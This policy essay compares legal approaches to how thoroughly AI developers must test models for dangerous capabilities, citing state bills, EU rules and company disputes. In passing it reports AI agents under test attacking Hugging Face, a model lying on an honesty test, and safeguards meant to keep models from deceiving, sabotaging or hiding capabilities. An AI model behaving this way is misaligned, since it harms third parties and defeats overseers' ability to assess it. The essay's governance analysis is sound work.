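| Conclusive defence | The claim of poor testing fails, apart from any listed exceptions | Show that the model is risky, but not that the developer tested badly |
| Rebuttable presumption | The other side has to prove poor testing | Support that proof, perhaps together with evidence that the developer knew of a better scaffold |
| Relevant evidence | The court weighs the protocol against everything else | Outweigh the protocol, if the court finds the result persuasive |
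| Factor in a fine | A finding of poor testing stands, but the fine is smaller | Establish the breach, with a fine of, say, €60 million instead of €100 million |

Only a conclusive defence reliably ends the argument over adequacy, and even then the two sides can dispute whether the developer followed the protocol. The value of a presumption depends on what evidence is needed to rebut it. In the invented case, the law could require proof that the developer knew its test was inadequate, which would protect the developer strongly, or it could accept any contrary evidence. Under the weaker wording, the regulator would present its 61 tasks, the developer would reply that the result proved the model was capable but not that the developer had been careless, and the two sides would again be arguing over whether the test was adequate.

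A defence against private lawsuits in California or Ohio would not stop the European Commission from imposing a fine. A developer that sells one model worldwide would need similar protection in each jurisdiction, or at least protocols that one set of tests could satisfy.

### What legislators have tried

#### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 came closest of any bill to offering legal protection in exchange for testing, though it relied on certification instead of a fixed protocol. As Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described it, the original bill offered "certain legal protections" to companies that chose to meet voluntary safety standards. The state attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to write the standards and certify AI models and applications.

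The first version offered very strong protection from liability. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the model or application's certification at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defence. (An affirmative defence defeats a claim if the defendant proves the necessary facts.) The only exception was intentional misconduct. The Judiciary Committee's analysis noted that the protection covered deployers as well as developers. In its example, a company could notice serious faults in a certified self-driving system, put the cars on the road anyway and still escape liability for a pedestrian's death.

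In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that only developers could use. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it was close to the weaker wording described above. The committee passed the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

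The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 dropped even the presumption. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is roughly what ordinary tort law would have allowed anyway. Developers do not have to undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable.

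The enacted law could still produce something like an elicitation protocol. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods when they apply. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Whatever they write would count only as evidence in a lawsuit.

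A fixed protocol would help with two of the objections to SB 813. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" lacked objective criteria, and a protocol with stated budgets would partly meet that complaint. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned that certifiers competing for customers would have an incentive to lower their standards. A single public protocol would remove the temptation to shop for a lenient certifier, although companies could still lobby whoever wrote it.

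The trade association BSA objected that California might diverge from international standards, and the same objection would apply to a fixed protocol. If three governments prescribed different scaffolds, developers would run three tests, and results would be comparable only within each jurisdiction.

#### Illinois and the federal RISE Act

SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), offered broader protection for less certain testing. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or through conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it.

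The protocol only had to include a "high-level summary" of testing procedures. The bill set no minimum effort, so a developer that promised one attempt per task and made one attempt could have qualified. The bill also waived the publication requirements if the developer did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. Under-elicitation makes differences harder to foresee, so weak testing of one model could have helped a developer skip the requirements for the next.

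A developer with a substantially similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's requirements under Article 56, which covers codes of practice, or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity in the EU, but in Illinois it could have protected a developer from negligence claims over mass casualties.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261. Experts told the magazine that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass because its approach to corporate liability was so weak. After several deadline extensions, the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Another bill, SB 315, did advance. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit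 requirements* describes that bill's transparency and audit duties, which state authorities would enforce.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower federal bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on June 12, 2025. It would have made developers immune from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used an AI product to serve a client. It would not have covered a criminal's use of a model to break into a network. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argued that differing state liability rules created uncertainty and discouraged investment.

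To qualify, a developer had to publish its model's specification and a model card, a technical document describing, among other things, how it had evaluated the product. The card had to be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. Because that standard moves with the industry, it gives less certainty than a number and lets the whole industry stay at a low level. The immunity did not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer could also lose it by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure, if the delay caused harm. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

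#### Ohio's cybersecurity law

Ohio has enacted a similar safe harbor for data breaches. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a business an affirmative defence against tort claims that a lack of reasonable security led to a breach. To qualify, the business must have created, maintained and complied with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The statute names the frameworks, including several from NIST and the international ISO 27000 family. When a publisher revises its framework, businesses have one year to conform to the new version.

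The Ohio law shows that legislators can attach strong protection to technical documents that other bodies write and update, but it is a less direct precedent for elicitation. A court may still have to decide what was reasonable, because a security program's proper scale depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data, its resources and the cost of security tools. The law also serves a very large number of businesses with broadly similar problems. Ohio's legislators could list frameworks that already existed, while a legislature that wanted to do the same for elicitation would first need a protocol worth listing.

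None of these measures prescribes a number of attempts, a token budget or any other minimum for elicitation. They show that American legislators have mostly been reluctant to grant legal protection in exchange for AI safety procedures, but not how legislators would treat a demanding, specific test.

### The incentive to do more than the minimum

Opponents of SB 813 feared that developers who received protection would do only the minimum required. The Judiciary Committee's analysis warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. It added that companies deploying a certified product would have a reason not to examine its dangers, so that nobody could later show they had caused harm intentionally.

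A hypothetical example shows when this is right. Suppose that after completing a protocol, a developer could spend another €1 million on testing and lower the chance of a €100 million fine for under-elicitation from 10% to 5%. Under an open duty, the extra testing saves €5 million in expected fines, well above its cost. Under a conclusive defence, it saves nothing. Under a presumption that the regulator would overcome in one case out of five, it saves €1 million, and the developer breaks even.

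Supporters of a safe harbor should concede the point about a conclusive defence. They can reply that the open duty looks better in this calculation than it would in practice, because a developer rarely knows how much an extra €1 million of testing would lower its legal risk, but does know that finding more capability could delay its launch. The two systems should be compared by how much testing companies do under each, and a demanding protocol might well raise the total even if nobody went beyond it. Most of the developers in the Future of Life Institute's table disclosed nothing about their elicitation, so the table is no evidence that the freedom to choose led them to test thoroughly.

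The protection could also be much narrower than in the original SB 813, which covered almost any negligence by anyone who used a certified product. A safe harbor for elicitation need only protect the developer from claims that it should have tested harder. The developer would still have to reduce the risks it knew about, including any revealed by the approved tests, report incidents, and reassess the model when circumstances changed.

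Deliberate ignorance is harder to deal with. If a developer loses protection when it learns that the protocol misses something, it has a reason not to find out. The RISE Act had this weakness because discovering a failure was one of the triggers for its 30-day deadline. One solution is for the protocol to require experts to spend a minimum amount of time on open-ended searching after the scripted tests. The law could then treat what the experts found separately from the adequacy of the scripted tests. A developer whose model solved 22 tasks with the prescribed method and 61 in the open-ended search would keep its protection against a claim of poor testing, but it would have to report the higher result and act on it before release.

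## The case for an open duty to test at the state of the art

An open duty requires developers to test with the best methods of the day, without prescribing budgets. A developer that knew of a better scaffold but tested with a simple one would therefore be in breach. If following a fixed protocol were a conclusive defence, the developer could use the prescribed scaffold knowing that it suited its model badly and still be protected.

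### Who knows how to test a model

A developer's staff usually know more than any outsider about how to get good work out of their model. They know which tools it used in training, which prompts confuse it and roughly when extra tokens stop helping. The best way to elicit capabilities can also differ significantly between models, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules*, a book chapter on how specific AI regulation should be. Two companies could therefore both comply by using a prescribed scaffold that brings out nearly all of one model's capability and much less of the other's.

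Partly for this reason, Schuett and colleagues opposed a detailed testing regime in 2024. They described evaluation as more art than science, and elicitation as a particularly challenging part of it. They wanted the requirements to stay abstract in legislation, regulations and even voluntary standards. That would rule out a harmonised standard with fixed budgets, the route that would give an EU developer the most protection.

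An open duty also covers new methods without being redrafted. If a better scaffold came into general use a month before the developer's test, the developer would have to consider it, even if the standards committee was not due to meet until the following year.

Schuett and colleagues add that principles encourage companies to invest in better safety practices, whereas prescribed measures give them little reason to look for others. This argument is weaker for elicitation than for most safety work, because a cheaper safeguard saves a developer money, while a better way of finding dangerous capabilities mostly brings it bad news. But companies already build better scaffolds and tools because customers pay for models that finish their tasks, so elicitation methods would probably keep improving anyway. An open duty would oblige developers to use those improvements in their safety tests too.

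### The drafters' reasons

The Code's recitals give two reasons for open wording. Under recital (f) in the European Commission's text, signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge" and that the Code should encourage developers to advance the state of the art. Under the same recital, if a developer can show equal or better safety by more efficient means, its method deserves recognition and consideration for wider use. Suppose a developer finds that three attempts with a new scaffold bring out as much capability as ten with the old one. Recital (f) supports letting it run only three, while a ten-attempt rule would require seven more.

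In recital (i), signatories accept that the pace of AI development makes it particularly important to interpret the Code by its purpose, so that it remains "effective, relevant, and future-proof". They also accept that the Code is to be read together with any AI Office guidance. The AI Office could therefore clarify what state-of-the-art elicitation involves without waiting for a new Code.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked for guidance of this kind in a public statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The statement is mostly about what should follow the Code, and the reasons for the Code's open wording are in the recitals. The chairs and vice-chairs recommend regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Between reviews, they want the AI Office to keep providing guidance on how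 to comply in light of new developments.

On that schedule, a token budget in the Code could be almost two years old when a developer relied on it, while the AI Office could change a budget in guidance within months. For example, it could announce in March that cyber tests should normally allow ten attempts, then raise the number in June. Developers would know what the Office expected, which would give them much of the predictability of a protocol, but they would have no safe harbor.

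Markus Anderljung co-wrote *From Principles to Rules* and was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code, so the Code's wording is not independent support for the chapter's argument.

### The tugboat radios

American negligence law has a well-known precedent for holding a whole industry to a higher standard than its own. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* headed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that part of the route. A gale struck the next day, and one barge from each tow sank. A government station had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, but neither tug received them because the only radios on board, the masters' own, didn't work.

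No statute required coastwise tugs to carry a radio receiver. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, nevertheless found that the owner had a duty to supply one, because the use of radio was "almost a universal practice". One master had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had receivers.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) upheld the result but did not accept that description of the industry. Only one line generally equipped its tugs with radios, and the others at most relied on their crews for them. Hand still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that common practice is usually a good guide to what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so the courts must have the last word.

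Later American courts have cited Hand's ruling alongside *Helling v. Carey* (1974). In that case, a Washington state court held that eye doctors could be negligent for not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, even though such testing was not standard practice in their profession.

The same reasoning supports the Code's decision to set the state of the art above accepted industry practice, which was a poor guide when the Code appeared. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It judged the Code far more demanding than what companies were doing. If those companies had written a testing protocol by consensus, they might well have made their own low level of effort the legal standard.

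*The T.J. Hooper* has limits as a precedent for elicitation, even apart from being American law. Hand did not need the broad statement about lagging industries, because some owners or masters had thought radios necessary and the court could find that they were right. The device was also cheap, reasonably reliable and easy to buy, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. The closest equivalent is a developer that leaves out a familiar technique that takes little effort to add, such as a scaffold that passes error messages back to the model. The case helps much less in deciding whether a developer that allowed 2 million tokens should have allowed 5 million or 50 million.

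### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators and independent outsiders watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable.

They offer two sets of questions for deciding how far to go. The first is about how specific a requirement should be, and covers how well people understand the risks, whether anyone knows what would reduce them, how much legal certainty matters and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. The second is about who should write the details, and covers the expertise and incentives of legislators, regulators and standards bodies, how quickly each can update a text, and how well one can oversee another.

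Several of the answers have changed since 2024.

| Question | Answer in 2024 | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do people understand the risks? | Poorly, and the risks change quickly | Probably better for cyber, which developers and some governments now test, but the risks still change quickly |
| Do best practices exist? | No | In part: several bodies have published guidance, but NIST's draft describes consistent practice as only beginning to emerge |
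| Do regulators have expertise and information? | Little | More: some governments run their own tests, and the AI Office can demand information and access |
| How much does legal certainty matter? | Less than flexibility, since large developers can handle uncertainty | More than before, since the AI Office can now enforce the duty |
| Do companies' incentives match the public interest? | No | No clear change |

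Most of these changes favour more specific rules, but the published guidance deals mainly with techniques and steps, and much less with how many attempts or tokens are enough. Schuett and colleagues already thought in 2024 that rules on what companies must report could be quite specific. By their criteria, a rule that every developer must disclose how many attempts it made, its token budget and its scaffold looks reasonable now, but a rule that fixes the budget is harder to justify.

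Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the argument about incentives doesn't clearly favour either side. A company that would rather not find anything might interpret a principle too leniently, but it might also follow a rule to the letter and look no further.

Regulation can also become less specific over time. In their example, American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and started moving towards principles in the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Those regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, whereas AI regulators have had to start with less.

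### What the regulator has to measure

The Code's requirement to minimise under-elicitation resembles a performance standard, which sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. After Volkswagen's diesel scandal, Coglianese (2015) argued in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such standards work only when regulators can be sure how firms actually perform. An open duty is therefore most likely to fail where regulators lack that assurance, so they have to plan how they will monitor firms that use their freedom.

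A regulator can measure exhaust emissions, but nobody can observe what a model could have scored with perfect elicitation. A re-test gives only a lower limit on that score. The model solved 22 tasks in the developer's test and 61 in the regulator's, so the developer missed at least 39. If the model had solved only 22 in the regulator's test too, the developer could still have missed some.

The AI Office can therefore catch some poor tests by re-testing but can never confirm that a test was good. It will catch few poor tests unless its testers are at least as skilled as the developer's or have larger budgets. Where re-testing doesn't settle whether a test was good enough, the Office has to examine the developer's conduct, using records of what the team tried and why it stopped. The open duty then works more like ordinary negligence law than a performance standard.

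This doesn't by itself make a fixed protocol better. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) advises governments to examine the alternatives just as carefully, including how they would enforce each one. A fixed protocol is easier to enforce, but the attempts and tokens a regulator would count don't measure under-elicitation either.

### When the best methods are secret

The AI Office and the courts may struggle to establish what the state of the art was when a developer ran its test. Coxe and Hand disagreed about how common radios were on tugs, which anyone could have checked by going aboard, but an elicitation method may exist only on one company's servers. The Code does little to make such methods public because, as CSET notes, it requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only under limited conditions.

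One reply is that the duty should not extend to a rival's secrets. Hand wrote of "new and available devices", and a technique that a competitor keeps secret is not available. A fair version of the duty would cover published methods, tools on the market and whatever the developer already had. Including the developer's own techniques is important because its safety team could hardly claim that a better scaffold was beyond the state of the art if its product team had been using that scaffold for months.

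The AI Office may also know more about the field than any single company, because it receives reports from all the signatories. It could describe a promising technique in general guidance without naming its inventor. But it has to respect commercial confidentiality, and a company whose technique becomes a requirement for everyone may describe its next one in less detail. In recital (e), signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods but do not promise to share them.

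### Judging an old test fairly

*The T.J. Hooper* offers some help against hindsight bias, because Hand considered what the masters could have known before the storm. The evening forecast predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong", well short of the gale that followed, and Hand asked what a prudent master would have done with that forecast. He also gave less weight to one master's admission that he would have turned back, because the lawyer's question had called the forecast a "storm warning".

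The AI Office could similarly give outside experts the model and the research available on the date of the first test, and ask them to plan an evaluation without telling them the re-test result. They might still guess that something had gone wrong, since a regulator has little reason to convene a panel about a test whose result was confirmed. Including a few undisputed tests would make guessing harder.

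Other companies' behaviour at the time is also useful evidence. Besides the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, only four tugs with three loaded barges had left Virginia that afternoon, and all four took shelter. Hand valued their masters' decisions as expert opinion formed on the spot, but noted that some had taken shelter partly because others did. The AI Office would also have few comparisons, since the duty would cover perhaps 5 to 15 developers, and developers copy one another too. This evidence would be strongest when several companies had independently adopted a technique that the developer left out.

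### Can a small regulator carry the duty?

The drafting chairs doubted that the AI Office was ready. Their statement on the Future of Life Institute page called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They also wanted a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the AI Office's work. A regulator without such a unit would struggle to establish what the state of the art had been on a given date.

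The workload looks manageable if the AI Office re-tests selectively. In the earlier illustration, ten developers run 120 sets of tests a year. If each re-test took four people four weeks, repeating all of them would take 1,920 person-weeks, or about 44 people working 44 weeks a year. Repeating one in ten would take four or five people. Developers would not know which tests the AI Office would repeat, so even a small sample would give them a reason to test properly.

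Finding those people is harder, because they need to be about as good at elicitation as the companies' own staff. The chairs pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does. They urged the Commission to change its recruitment rules. The Commission can also appoint outside experts for a re-test, though many of the best will have worked for the companies concerned.

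Schuett and colleagues reply that assessing a company's practices is significantly easier than specifying them. This is convincing when assessment means reading a developer's records and asking why it stopped at 2 million tokens, but less so for a re-test, where the regulator has to do the elicitation itself. However, a fixed protocol would also require expertise, because somebody would have to choose the budgets and scaffolds and update them as models changed.

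## The case for holding developers to the protocol they publish

Under the third approach, the developer chooses its testing method but must publish it and answer for any departure from it. Legislators don't have to pick a number of attempts, and regulators don't have to work out what the state of the art was on a given date. As under an open duty, the developer can also adopt a better method straight away.

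In the invented dispute, the developer allowed one attempt and 2 million tokens per task. Whether that was a breach would depend on what it had published beforehand.

| Published commitment | Was the test a breach? | What the regulator's 61 tasks would add |
|---|---|---|
| "At least ten attempts and 10 million tokens per task" | Yes, and the logs prove it | Nothing that the regulator needs |
| "One attempt and 2 million tokens per task" | No | Evidence that the protocol was weak |
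| "Appropriate elicitation" | Unclear | Evidence in an argument about what "appropriate" meant |

A developer that promised ten attempts can hardly object that it is being judged by a standard invented afterward, since it wrote the rule itself before either test. But this approach also protects a developer that promised very little, and it cannot settle a dispute if the promise is vague.

### California's SB 53

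California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

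The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting and assessing capability thresholds, using outside evaluators, and incorporating standards and industry best practices. Elicitation is not on the list, so a company could comply without publishing a number of attempts or a token budget. The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not help that it gives a human hacker. A company could therefore leave tests of such help out of its framework.

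The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, and can include them in a system card. It may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years. A company could therefore leave a secret scaffold out of the public version, but it would still have the record if the state investigated.

A developer violates the act if it fails to comply with its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company promised in its framework to allow ten attempts on each of 100 tasks but allowed only one per task, a court might find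 one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception does not cover breaches of the framework, so a company that ran fewer attempts than its framework promised would still be in violation, even if the mistake was honest. But the exception could let a court consider the quality of a test. If a developer announced that its model could not carry out a serious cyberattack after allowing only one attempt per task, the attorney general could argue that no reasonable company would have made that claim on so little evidence. This would restore part of the open duty, but only for public statements.

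A company can also weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently cut the number of attempts from ten to three, test a model and publish the new version four weeks later. The act does not make clear which version would govern the test.

SB 53 gives California no power to test models itself, so a breach would usually have to be discovered through the company's own documents, an outside test or an employee. The act therefore bars retaliation against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report violations. This protection may matter more for elicitation than for most duties, because few people outside a company can see how many attempts it ran.

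### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act close to California's law.

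| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how the company "handles" the same ten |
| Minimum elicitation effort | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for a breach of the framework | Attorney general | Attorney general |

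The amendments cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

The words "in detail" give New York a better argument against a developer that promises only "appropriate elicitation" in its framework. The state can also make rules, and under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could perhaps require every developer to publish its number of attempts, token budget and scaffold. A rule setting the number of attempts would be harder to defend, because the act is mainly about disclosure.

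### What Congress could change

Both laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrides them, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not itself repeal any state law.

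Congressional drafts have gone further. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). After the November elections, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

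A federal duty of care would resemble the open duty to test at the state of the art, and a developer could breach it while following its own protocol perfectly. If federal law preempted state law without replacing it, the published protocol would become a voluntary promise again.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

In an early test of SB 53, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

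Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had set out this reading in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that its own experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

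Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

The ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence whether or not it had installed the safeguards. It also made elicitation more important, because if the proxy tests underestimated the model's autonomy, the safeguards would have been required even under OpenAI's reading. The company both interpreted its own rule and ran the tests that determined whether the rule applied.

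Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and the same approach could partly remedy ambiguity in published protocols. Courts are normally reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, but that reluctance makes less sense when the accused company wrote it. A legislature could require the stricter reading of any ambiguous commitment, although companies might respond by promising less.

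The complaint has produced no known ruling or penalty. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, about a more specific promise. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53, which promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that the new framework explained how its existing practices met regulatory requirements. This complaint leaves OpenAI less room to argue about wording, because anyone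 can check whether a system card contains a tier.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July incident in which AI agents that the company was testing attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law in its caption and opens with OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring during testing. The attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, and in August OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

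### How specific the published protocols are

Published frameworks contain few commitments precise enough to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, and the median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

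The benchmark is demanding for a young field, and some of the scoring is subjective. A company may also test more thoroughly than it commits to in its framework. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could commit to much more without developing new practices.

Companies disclose more about elicitation in their reports on finished tests, though unevenly. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers, five disclosed nothing and the other three varied in what they disclosed. Anthropic described how its scaffold for one cyber test reset and summarised the model's work, and how its testers rewrote prompts after studying failures. Google DeepMind gave run budgets for tests of machine-learning research of either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours either way.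 OpenAI reported using further training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" but did not specify which tests got which technique. A reader could therefore roughly reconstruct Google DeepMind's time budget, but could not tell whether an OpenAI score came from a good scaffold or from none.

Even detailed reports of this kind do not bind a developer in future. A developer whose system card reports 12 attempts per task can allow a different number for the next model. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework, but requires only that its system card be complete and not misleading. For the third approach to work as a baseline, the developer would have to move the elicitation details from the card into the framework before the test.

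A company can be good at eliciting capabilities without setting precise thresholds for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming, but urged it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

A common reporting format would at least make the gaps obvious. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed one, STREAM, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and produced a three-page template meant to help outsiders judge whether a model report gives enough detail to assess a test's rigour. STREAM is a standard for reporting, so a developer that allowed one attempt per question could meet it by disclosing the limit.

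### Whether exposure corrects a weak baseline

Critics of this approach expect developers to write themselves easy rules. The law gives them a reason to, because precise promises expose them to penalties that vague ones mostly avoid. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls that framework significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy because it defines risk tiers without binding safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns on these issues, but the Future of Life Institute likewise urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

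Commercial pressure can affect a developer's tests as well as its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a vague protocol allows a developer to test a model half-heartedly, which is the easiest way to find that it lacks a capability.

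Precise numerical limits help, but companies can still dispute when they apply. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not cover coding models.

Google had a similar dispute over when to test. Its framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, scored 84.6% on a benchmark where the company's Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on an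 entirely new model. A protocol that specifies ten attempts therefore also needs to specify which models and updates require them.

Defenders can reply that outsiders know about these cases only because the companies published their rules. The Midas Project's complaints and Stelling and colleagues' scores also depended on published rules. Gallagher also reports that Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, argues that technologists should lead because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. On this view, public comparison gradually pushes weak companies towards their better rivals.

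The reply works fairly well against a weak number, because a company that publishes "one attempt per task" next to a rival's ten has to explain itself to customers, journalists and legislators. Vague wording is harder to challenge, since nobody can compare "appropriate elicitation" with "rigorous elicitation". Vagueness is therefore probably both more serious and easier to fix. A law could require every framework to state the number of attempts, the token budget, the scaffold and the stopping rule, but let the developer choose the values.

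Even when a developer is caught departing from its protocol, the penalty must be large enough to deter others from doing the same. Suppose running the promised ten attempts would delay a launch by a week, and a week's sales were worth $20 million. A company willing to take the risk would find a single $1 million penalty cheap. Gallagher proposes a more ambitious remedy modelled on financial accounting, in which an independent expert board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. This would take the choice of method away from developers and bring testing back closer to a fixed protocol.

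### A public list of testing choices

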